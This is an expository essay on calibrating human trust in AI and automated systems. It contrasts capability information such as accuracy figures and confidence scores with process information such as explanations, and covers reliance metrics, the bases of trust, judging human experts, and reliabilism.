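# Capability-Oriented and Process-Oriented Trust Calibration: Whether to Trust a System for What It Can Do or for How It Works

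## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. The idea comes from research on pilots, plant operators and others who supervise machines. It now covers anyone who takes advice from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a doctor with an automated reading of a scan, a loan officer with a risk score, or a student with an answer from a chatbot. Each must decide whether to act on the system's output, and can do harm by acting on a wrong output or discarding a right one.

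Designers can help people with that decision in two broad ways. They can tell users how well the system performs, for instance by stating its accuracy or known limits, or they can show how it arrives at its outputs, for instance with an explanation. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 publications on trust calibration and listed this difference between capabilities and process as one of four dimensions along which such efforts vary. Judging which way works better requires knowing what the right amount of trust is and how to tell whether a person has it.

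### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Much later work uses this definition. Trust does not arise when the outcome is certain or does not matter.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do what the user trusts it to do. Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they form an impression of it, which may be too high or too low.

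Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting a system when it is right. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits that these could have brought. Human-factors researchers often call overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse.

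Trust affects reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See treat trust as part of a chain, taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A heavy workload can also lead people to rely on a system they doubt, as when someone who cannot watch all six of her screens leaves one to a program she distrusts. Self-confidence matters too, since a person who trusts a system may trust herself more than the system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but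 still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a similar split when they interviewed eight computer science graduate students about sources of help with their studies. The students thought highly of teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent, and they used chatbots heavily, in private and at any hour, despite doubting them. One student, who called AI "terrible at math", said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and they rely on self-reports. However, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence of a similar pattern, in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it.

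A designer can therefore change users' trust as intended and still fail to change their reliance. A warning label might lower the student's opinion of the chatbot even further without changing whether the student uses it at 2 AM.

### What makes trust appropriate

Calibration, in Lee and See's narrow sense, is one of three properties they use to describe how well trust fits trustworthiness. It is the correspondence between the level of trust and the level of capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

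Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones. If a user rates her trust at 75 out of 100 for a program that is right 60% of the time, and at 80 for one that is right 95% of the time, her resolution is poor, because a large difference in capability makes only a small difference in her trust.

Specificity is how much a person's trust varies across a system's functions and with changing conditions. A person with high functional specificity trusts a translation program for French, where it is good, and doubts it for Finnish, where it is poor, while someone with low functional specificity has one opinion of the whole program. Temporal specificity is sensitivity to changes over time and in the surroundings. A driver with high temporal specificity trusts a lane-keeping system less once snow covers the road markings, instead of going by its long-run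 record in all weather.

A user's trust can be well calibrated on average and still lead to bad decisions. If her trust in the translation program equals its average quality over all languages, she will accept too much of the Finnish and spend too long rechecking the French. This holds whether her trust rests on performance, process or purpose, the three bases that Lee and See distinguish.

### When to rely

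If all errors are equally bad, a user does best to rely on the system whenever it is more likely than she is to be right about the case at hand. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) builds on this comparison and calls the two probabilities the correctness likelihoods of the AI and the human. Let *s* be the system's chance of being right, *u* the user's, and *c* the constant loss from an error. The expected loss is *c*(1 − *s*) if she follows the system and *c*(1 − *u*) if she follows her own judgment, so the system is the better guide exactly when *s* is greater than *u*.

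The choice between user and system only matters when they disagree, and whichever is more accurate overall is also more likely to be right in those cases. This is because the chance that the system alone is right equals its accuracy, *s*, minus the chance that both are right, and the chance that the user alone is right equals the user's accuracy, *u*, minus that same amount. When some errors are worse than others, as a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, the user has to compare the expected harm from relying on each source, and the less accurate source may be the better choice.

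A system's accuracy on the case at hand can differ from its average accuracy, and the difference affects when a user should rely on it. Imagine a user who is right 70% of the time on cases of every kind. The system is right on 95% of the easy cases, which make up 60% of the total, and on 57.5% of the hard cases, which make up the other 40%. Its overall accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.575 = 0.80. If the user knows only this figure, she should always rely on the system, and she will be right 80% of the time. If she can also tell easy cases from hard ones, she will rely on the system for the easy cases and on herself for the hard ones, where she is more accurate. She will then be right 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 85% of the time. Knowing only the average therefore leaves her 5 percentage points below what is possible, even though the average is accurate and she uses it correctly.

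*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls these scores the baseline and the benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the user's score alone and the system's score alone, here 80%. The benchmark is the best score possible from choosing between the two case by case using all the information shown, here 85%. The gap between them is the most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case, and it is sometimes very small. In the paper's reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI outperformed the participants so consistently that the benchmark was barely above the baseline.

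How a user should rely on a system also depends on the pattern of its errors. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the user should rely on the system always or never, depending on which of them performs better on average. Judging each case separately becomes worthwhile when the errors are systematic, such as when the system is weak on hard cases.

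Guo and colleagues divide a user's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The user who always relies on the system loses 5 points, all of them reliance loss. A user who relies on it in the right share of cases, 60%, but picks them at random is right 76% of the time (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.70), and her missing 9 points are all discrimination loss. These examples are slightly simplified, because Guo and colleagues measure the rate of reliance only over cases where the user and the system disagree.

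Guo and colleagues applied this split to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants relied on the advice too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their performance loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and a general warning to trust the AI less would have barely reduced that loss.

The decision rule requires the probability that the system is right and the probability that the user is right, and people tend to judge their own poorly. Ma and colleagues point out that self-confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, so a user who is told that the system is unsure may fall back on her own judgment when it is even worse. To supply the second probability, they modelled the rules each person seemed to follow and estimated from similar cases how often those rules would give the right answer. They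 tested this with 293 participants, who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants whose support used both probabilities showed more appropriate trust than those whose support used only the system's confidence.

A user who follows the better guide can still be wrong. The user in the example who relies on the system for every easy case will be wrong on 5% of them, and an experimenter who scores each case by its outcome will record those errors as overreliance. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Guo and colleagues object that this definition mixes up the user's beliefs, her decision and the result. They also find that it leads to contradictions. A person who does worse with AI advice than the AI does alone would seem to have relied on it too little, yet the case-by-case count in such experiments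 often shows that she lost more by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting correct advice. Counts of overreliance are useful for comparing groups that face the same cases, but they do not prove that anyone decided badly.

The rule hardly applies to some decisions. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. The hiker goes left, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the recommendation matched its quality, but we can tell little from this about whether she decided well, because she could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

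Benk and Sokol argue that calibration requires a correct answer that somebody can know, a stable standard for judging the system, and a decision whose goals and options are already fixed. They accept the concept for well-defined problems, but object that researchers apply it to medicine, finance and personal advice without checking these conditions. They also argue that many experiments meet the conditions only by reducing an open-ended problem to a closed one.

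### How researchers measure calibration

A trust questionnaire cannot measure calibration on its own, because calibration depends on both trust and capability, and the questionnaire measures only trust. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to make one such questionnaire's scores easier to interpret. They surveyed 938 people about facial recognition or biometric payment and also asked them to describe their trust in words. They regard moderate-to-high trust as desirable and "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That caution is sensible, but even moderate trust is too much for a system that often fails.

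*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment. Such scores can mislead. In an older experiment reported by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while the others detected 18.7%. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much empirical work still treats trust as a single overall self-report.

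Wischnewski and colleagues included only studies that compared trust with the system's ability in their survey. They excluded experiments that showed only that trust rose after an explanation, because nobody could tell whether the rise was warranted. In the remaining studies, they found three methods.

The most common test of calibration gives some participants a reliable system and others an unreliable one, to see whether participants trust the reliable system more. This is a relative measure. Suppose the systems are right 90% and 60% of the time, and participants estimate 95% and 85%. The result counts as calibration because the order is correct, even though participants overestimate the weaker system's accuracy by 25 points.

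Other researchers compute the correlation between trust and capability as the system's reliability varies. This comes closer to the definition, but a correlation does not measure the level of trust or the size of its changes. If capability takes the values 60, 70, 80 and 90 and trust takes the values 80, 85, 90 and 95, the correlation is perfect even though the user overtrusts the system throughout. Merritt and colleagues, who used a measure of this type, conceded that people whose trust is very sensitive to reliability may overreact when reliability changes.

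The third method is to work out the ideal behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the ideal number of images to delegate. Depending on the aid's reliability, delegating 18 images might count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This method provides an absolute standard, but it measures reliance, which may not reflect trust. As Wischnewski and colleagues observe, a participant may delegate 18 images just to save work.

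Another difficulty with measures of behaviour is that a user whose final answer agrees with the system's may have followed its advice or may already have thought the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight the share of decisions that agreed with the AI, and eight the share that people changed after seeing its advice. None of these measures shows whether people followed the advice in the right cases.

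Schemmer and colleagues get round this by having each participant answer twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because the final answer then cannot reveal whom the person relied on. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
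- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

To illustrate the ratios, suppose the user from the earlier example answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and her errors are independent of the system's among the easy questions and among the hard ones. Both are then right on 560 questions, only the system on 240, only the user on 140, and neither on 60.

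| What the user does when the system disagrees | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 of 240 (0%) | 140 of 140 (100%) | 700 |
| Always switches | 240 of 240 (100%) | 0 of 140 (0%) | 800 |
| Switches at random, 60% of the time | 144 of 240 (60%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 760 |
| Switches on easy questions only | 171 of 240 (71%) | 119 of 140 (85%) | 850 |

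If a user switches without regard to the quality of the advice, her two percentages add up to 100, because any gain on one ratio is matched by an equal loss on the other. A sum above 100 means she distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. Even the best policy in the table does not reach 100% on both, because difficulty does not perfectly predict who is right.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the final performance exceeds what either the user or the system achieves alone. Only the last row passes this test. The test is harsh when the system is better on every kind of case, because the best policy is then to always follow the system, which can only match its score.

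The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why the two ratios should be read together. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and a control group of 100 people saw the AI's advice without any explanation. In this group, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues take the low figure as a sign of severe underreliance and the high one as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where switching would have helped them and in about 28% of those where it hurt them, which is close to what random switching would produce. The finding of underreliance also depends on the choice of reviews. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers selected reviews on which it was right only half the time, while participants on their own were right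 on 55.5%.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report relative AI reliance and ten use an older measure, under which every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice counts as overreliance. The 60 questions on which the user and the system are both wrong would also count as overreliance under this measure, although the advice only confirmed a mistake the user had already made.

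In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Newer work also uses this design, including Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studied advice from panels of up to five AIs. Ma and colleagues list asking people for an independent prediction among the techniques that lower reliance on AI, and people often ask a chatbot a question without first forming their own answer. Experiments with this design may therefore underestimate overreliance in ordinary use.

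## The difference between capability and process

A user deciding when to rely on a system can look at its results, or she can look at how it works and judge whether that is likely to give good results. Researchers studying trust in machines had drawn this distinction by the early 1990s, usually together with a third consideration, the machine's purpose.

### Performance, process and purpose

In the 1980s Shoshana Zuboff studied workplaces that were switching to computers. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a Christian Science Monitor review of her 1988 book, reports that these included paper mills, a drug manufacturer, a bank and an insurer. Mill operators who had checked the pulp at first hand now monitored it through a computer. The work was cleaner and safer, but some operators depended on a machine they did not trust, and others came to rely on it completely. Lee and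 See quote an operator from Zuboff's book who used to know how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from these signs.

Zuboff found that workers came to trust the new technology first through trial and error, then by understanding how it operated, and finally through a leap of faith. An operator might at first trust a controller because it has held the right temperature for a month, and later because she has learned how it responds to the sensors. Eventually she might trust it with a situation she has never seen it handle.

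John Lee and Neville Moray made a similar distinction in 1992, in research on people running a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. They named three bases of trust, which Lee and See later defined as follows:

- **Performance** is what the automation does. It covers current and past operation, including reliability, predictability and ability.
- **Process** is how the automation operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals.
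- **Purpose** is why the designers developed the automation, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

Performance is specific to a task, so a good record at one task may mean little for another. People who trust a system for its process trust the system itself rather than particular things it has done, so they can extend that trust to cases for which there is no record.

Purpose is a separate basis for trust because a system can have a good record and a sensible method and still be unsuited to the task. Suppose a hospital has a program for reading adults' chest scans, with an excellent record and a method the doctors understand. A doctor who uses it on an infant is using it for something its designers didn't intend. She can know this without knowing how accurate the program is on infants or how it works.

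Purpose also covers whose interests a system serves. Between people, this depends on goodwill, such as whether someone has a motive to lie. Machines have no goodwill, but Lee and See point out that designers build their own intentions into them. A shopping assistant may describe every product accurately and still steer customers towards the ones that earn its owner the largest commission.

People can trust a system because of its purpose before they have seen it do anything. Bonnie Muir had argued that trust in machines develops much as it does between romantic partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. In experiments published in 1996, she and Moray found the opposite order, with faith important early on and predictability last. Participants who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of purpose-based trust. Performance, process and purpose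 are therefore better understood as kinds of evidence than as stages that trust must pass through.

According to Lee and See, people also reason from one kind of evidence to another. They use a system's performance to infer how it works, and how it works to infer what its designers intended. They also reason in the other direction, from the designers' intentions to the process, and from the process to the performance they should expect. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict with one another or with what people observe. In management, for instance, it suffers badly when managers' actions do not match their stated intentions. Trust can be quite stable when it rests on several bases but fragile when it rests on only one.

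Such inferences can also be wrong. A radiologist who sees a program classify hundreds of scans correctly may conclude that it examines the tissue, when it actually detects a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the images of its sickest patients. She has received information only about the program's capability, but has formed a false belief about its process. Classifying the information a user receives is therefore clearer than classifying the beliefs she forms from it.

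### What the user has to work out

Wischnewski and colleagues took their dimension from Lee and See's model but left out purpose. In their introduction they contrast calibrations oriented towards "capabilities" with those oriented towards process, but they use "performance" in the heading of the section that explains the contrast. They mean the same thing by both words, since they describe performance calibrations as informing users about a system's capabilities and limitations. Strictly speaking, performance is what a system has done, which is evidence of its capability, or what it can do. Information about either concerns how good the outputs are, while process-oriented calibrations, such as explanations, concern the system's inner workings.

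Wischnewski and colleagues' central point is that users have to translate process information into an expectation about performance themselves. Consider a loan officer who learns that a program rated an applicant as risky mainly because of a short credit history. Before she can compare the program's chance of being right with her own, she has to understand the explanation, decide whether credit history is a good guide to an applicant like this one, and estimate how often a program that weighs it so heavily would be right. If she learns instead that the program is right about 85% of applicants with short credit histories, someone has already made that estimate for her. Because users differ in knowledge and experience, the researchers think some will probably benefit more than others from process information.

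Capability information also requires inference. The 85% describes a group, and the loan officer must still decide whether this applicant is typical of it. If the figure comes from another bank's customers, she must also decide whether it holds for her own bank's customers.

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, treat every judgment of trustworthiness as an inference from cues, like a judgment of personality. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so we infer it when a person wears colourful clothes and talks a lot. The accuracy of the judgment depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether the observer notices them and uses them well. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, likewise count performance metrics, explanations and documentation as trustworthiness cues.

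Even if everything a user learns is a cue, capability and process still differ, because she has to infer more from an explanation than from an accuracy figure. The figure estimates what she needs to know, so she only has to ask whether it is sound and whether it applies to her case. To get the same estimate from an explanation, she also needs a belief that connects the process to the results, such as a belief about how often people with short credit histories default. She may have no such belief, or a mistaken one.

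Capability and process information can each be given before or during use, and Wischnewski and colleagues treat timing as a separate dimension. A carmaker can provide capability information by publishing an autopilot's reliability in the manual or by having the car display the autopilot's confidence during the drive. A user can get process information from a general account of how a system works before she starts, or from an explanation with each output.

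### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) makes a similar distinction, but between causes of trust. It uses the term "contract" for what a person trusts a system to do. One contract might be that a model's answers are correct, and another that the model does not discriminate by race. A person trusts the model if they believe it can fulfill the contract and accept the risk that it will not.

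Intrinsic trust arises when a user can observe how a model reaches its decisions and the process matches her idea of good reasoning. Jacovi and Miller compare this to a doctor who seems more trustworthy because she justifies her claims with respected studies. Extrinsic trust comes from how the model behaves under evaluation. They compare this to trusting a doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses or graduated from an institute known for testing its students rigorously. For an AI model, the evidence can be its results on a test set, its record in actual use, or an expert's opinion. Extrinsic trust is therefore only as reliable as the evaluation it is based on. A user can't form intrinsic trust if she doesn't know what good reasoning on the task looks like.

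An expert's opinion is a source of extrinsic trust for a lay user even if the expert examined the model's reasoning, because the user receives only the verdict. Information about a model's process can therefore become a basis for extrinsic trust when one person passes it to another.

In Jacovi and Miller's account, both kinds of trust can be warranted, which means that the system's trustworthiness causes the trust. Their test is to make the model better or worse and see whether trust changes. A user who trusts a model because of its attractive interface will keep trusting it after its predictions get worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. Trust in sound reasoning and trust in a good record can both pass the test. Sound reasoning helps make a model trustworthy, while a good record results from its trustworthiness.

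Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, interprets the distinction differently. She ties intrinsic trust closely to actual trustworthiness, while extrinsic trust comes from features that could in principle exist without trustworthiness. She sees this as a matter of degree and places expert testimony and results on particular test sets towards the extrinsic end. She also suggests that transparency should aim at signals that produce intrinsic trust, whereas Jacovi and Miller do not rank the two kinds of trust in this way.

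Rosenstock's worry about separable signals has some merit. She cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a developer can train a model to do well on a test without making it better at much else. But process information can also be a poor guide to trustworthiness, because a developer can build a system that gives respectable explanations for poor answers. How easily someone could fake evidence is a separate question from whether it concerns capability or process.

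### Judging human experts

People had to choose between these kinds of evidence long before they had machines to trust. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and does not know enough to decide who is right. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

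An expert's arguments correspond to process information about a machine, and novices have trouble using them. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can judge whether they are true. A novice may also be unable to judge how well the premises support the conclusion. If she can judge both, the argument itself justifies the conclusion, and she no longer depends on the expert's authority.

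A listener who cannot judge two experts' arguments for herself may still learn something from how they argue. If one expert answers every point the other makes and never gets an answer in return, the best explanation may be that the expert with the answers knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification and considers it a delicate matter, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Someone reading a chatbot's fluent explanation of an unfamiliar subject has much the same problem.

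Track records are the counterpart of capability information, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices can check answers they could not have given themselves, because a question can be beyond them at one time and easy later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know. By checking an astronomer's earlier predictions in this way, a novice can establish that the astronomer has some special knowledge without acquiring any of it. Similarly, a car owner can see whether a mechanic's repair worked.

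However, novices can seldom get hold of the records. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to check how often each expert witness has been right. Users of AI may be better placed, because a developer can test a program on thousands of cases with known answers, which nobody could do with an expert witness. But where nobody can establish the right answer, even afterwards, there is no record to consult for a machine either.

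Evidence about interests and biases corresponds to purpose. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who paid for a study therefore gives a reader some reason to be more or less cautious about its conclusion, even if she knows nothing about its methods or the researchers' past results.

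Agreement and appraisals are second-hand evidence, since other experts may have looked at the arguments, the record or both. They may also have looked at neither. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and shows with probability theory that their agreement adds nothing to his word. If *H* is the claim, *X* the guru and *Y* someone who agrees with him, *Y*'s agreement is further evidence for *H* only if

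P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

If *Y* would follow *X* 80% of the time in either case, the two sides are equal and the novice should ignore *Y*. The same reasoning applies to a panel of AIs. Models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

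### Borderline cases

The point about translation gives a practical test for classifying information. It is capability information if the user learns from it how often the system's outputs are right, whether as a number, a rough statement or the probability that a single output is correct. It is process information if the user learns how the system produces its outputs and has to infer from that how often they are right. A statement of what a system is for is neither, which is another reason to keep purpose separate. The test concerns what the information is about, so a false accuracy figure is still capability information.

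| What the user learns | Does she learn how often outputs are right? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A model is 90% confident in this answer | Yes, for this answer | Capability |
| A lane-keeping system is unreliable in snow | Yes, roughly | Capability |
| Its camera follows painted lines, which snow covers | No | Process |
| A skin-cancer detector's training images mostly show pale skin | No | Process |
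| A chatbot's answer comes with a link to a web page | No | Process, if the chatbot used the page |

A confidence score gives the user an estimate of the chance that an output is correct, and Wischnewski and colleagues also count confidence as performance information. The score may look like process information because the system computes it from its own internals. If a developer displays an internal value of 0.9 but nobody has established how often outputs with that value are correct, the user has only a fact about the process and could mistake it for a probability. Engineers call a score calibrated if, for example, about 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. This is a property of the scores, so users may still trust a system too much or too little even when its scores are calibrated.

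Confidence scores and explanations can sometimes serve the same purpose. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose a credit model is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. A loan officer who knows only that its overall accuracy is 50% has no use for it. If she knows the pattern, she can be right about 80% of the time by following the model for salaried applicants and reversing its recommendation for self-employed ones.

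She could learn the pattern from a table of accuracy by group, or from confidence scores that are high for one group and low for the other. She could also learn it from an explanation, for instance if it showed that the model treats irregular income as a sign of default and she knew that in her town it is not. But she would then have to work out for herself which applicants the model gets wrong.

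The warning about snow is capability information, even though it contains no number, because it states a known limit. A driver can act on it immediately. In one driving simulator study that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, Helldin and colleagues also used snow to obscure the view and make an automated car less reliable.

The explanation of why the system fails in snow is process information. A driver who knows the camera follows painted lines can expect trouble in places the warning does not cover, such as a road with worn paint or a layer of wet leaves. But if nobody mentions snow, she has to think of it herself. A sentence such as "It fails in snow because snow covers the lines" contains both kinds of information. An experiment that compared this sentence with no message could not show which half changed the drivers' behaviour.

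A list of training data is a less typical kind of process information, because it does not describe how a system reaches any particular output. It still belongs in this category because a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its data, and the user has to infer the performance. Jacovi and Miller note that a model for classifying medical samples can do well on samples like those in its training set and poorly on samples with features that were rare there. A dermatologist who learns that the detector's training images mostly show pale skin may expect more errors on dark skin, but she can only guess how many more. If the developers tested the detector on patients with dark skin and published its accuracy, she would have capability information instead. The two kinds of information often appear in different documents. Jacovi and Miller associate accuracy with model cards, which report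 a model's performance metrics, and data quality with datasheets, which describe a dataset.

A link to a source is process information if the chatbot drew its answer from that page, because the user learns where the answer came from. A user who respects the source may trust the answer more, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respected studies. According to Jacovi and Miller, the patient need not understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and match what the doctor claims. But a chatbot can also produce an answer first and then search for a page to go with it, in which case the user can't learn from the link how the answer arose. Either way, the user can check the answer against the page without judging how good the chatbot is.

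## Does a good record justify reliance?

A user who knows a system's record, but nothing about how it works, can argue for relying on it as follows:

1. The system has been right at a high rate in tests.
2. The tests resemble the cases to come.
3. A high enough rate of success justifies reliance, whether or not anyone understands what causes it.

Therefore, reliance is justified.

How high a system's success rate must be depends on how accurate the user is and how much harm the errors of each cause. The claims about tests are factual and may hold for one system but not another, whereas the claim that success is enough is philosophical, so even a very long record will not persuade someone who rejects it.

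### Success without understanding

Some philosophers defend that claim by pointing to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have also used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, although why it works is still uncertain. In both cases, they relied on good evidence that the drug helped patients.

Plausible explanations, by contrast, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the treated group was developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control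 group.

This argument applies mainly to fields where theory is weak. Structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate what load a bridge will bear, so their explanations are good evidence. In medicine, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had reasons to expect each one to work. If a hospital rejects a more accurate program for one it can explain, some patients may go undiagnosed, and critics have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, so designers have a reason to build interpretable ones. That may be true, since an accurate program helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it, but it does not show that a doctor who relies on an accurate black box is making a mistake.

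The comparison with drugs has a weakness, however. A randomised trial compares outcomes for patients who received a treatment with outcomes for patients who did not. Developers usually test a diagnostic program by comparing its outputs with the recorded diagnoses of past patients. A program can match those diagnoses without improving anyone's health, for instance if doctors would have spotted the same tumours anyway. The history of medicine therefore supports relying on programs tested in similar trials more than on those with only a high test score.

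### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, a theory Goldman set out in 1979, leads to a similar conclusion. According to this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, so a person with good eyesight can be justified in believing what she sees even if she knows nothing about optics.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They point out that a simulation has far too many steps for anyone to inspect, so a scientist could hardly ever justifiably believe a result if she had to check every step first. They argue that she is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that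 the next cup will be good, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individuals and one of whole populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would affect.
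- **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers draw on what has and hasn't worked in earlier simulations.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than a good score. Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and describes reliability as a system's tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases. Past results are only one kind of evidence for that tendency. Some of the other evidence, such as the experts' choice of assumptions, is information about process. The theory thus supports relying on systems that nobody can follow step by step, but it gives less support to relying on results alone.

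Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that medical staff are justified in believing its results if it is reliable. But they deny that being justified in believing the results is enough to justify acting on them. Their example is a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

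Two doctors can accept the same risk estimate and reasonably make different decisions. Suppose one thinks that missing an infection is 19 times as bad as giving a baby antibiotics unnecessarily. She should treat whenever the risk is above 5%. A colleague who thinks it is only four times as bad should treat when the risk is above 20%. If the program correctly reports a risk of 10%, she will treat the baby and he will wait. A good record can justify accepting the 10% figure, but it cannot show which doctor is weighing the harms correctly. If the program recommended antibiotics instead of reporting a risk, the weighting built into it would replace the doctors' own.

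In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons to fear these algorithms. They and another critic pointed out that it is unclear how much weight the algorithms should have in treatment decisions. Durán and Jongsma (2021) agreed in *Response to our reviewers* that this is an open question.

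### The clairvoyant who never checked

*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) discusses an objection to reliabilism that the philosopher Laurence BonJour raised in 1980. BonJour imagines a clairvoyant man named Norman, whose hunches are always correct but who has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having such a power. Norman has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thinks it is irrational. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason for that belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he should give up his belief about the president.

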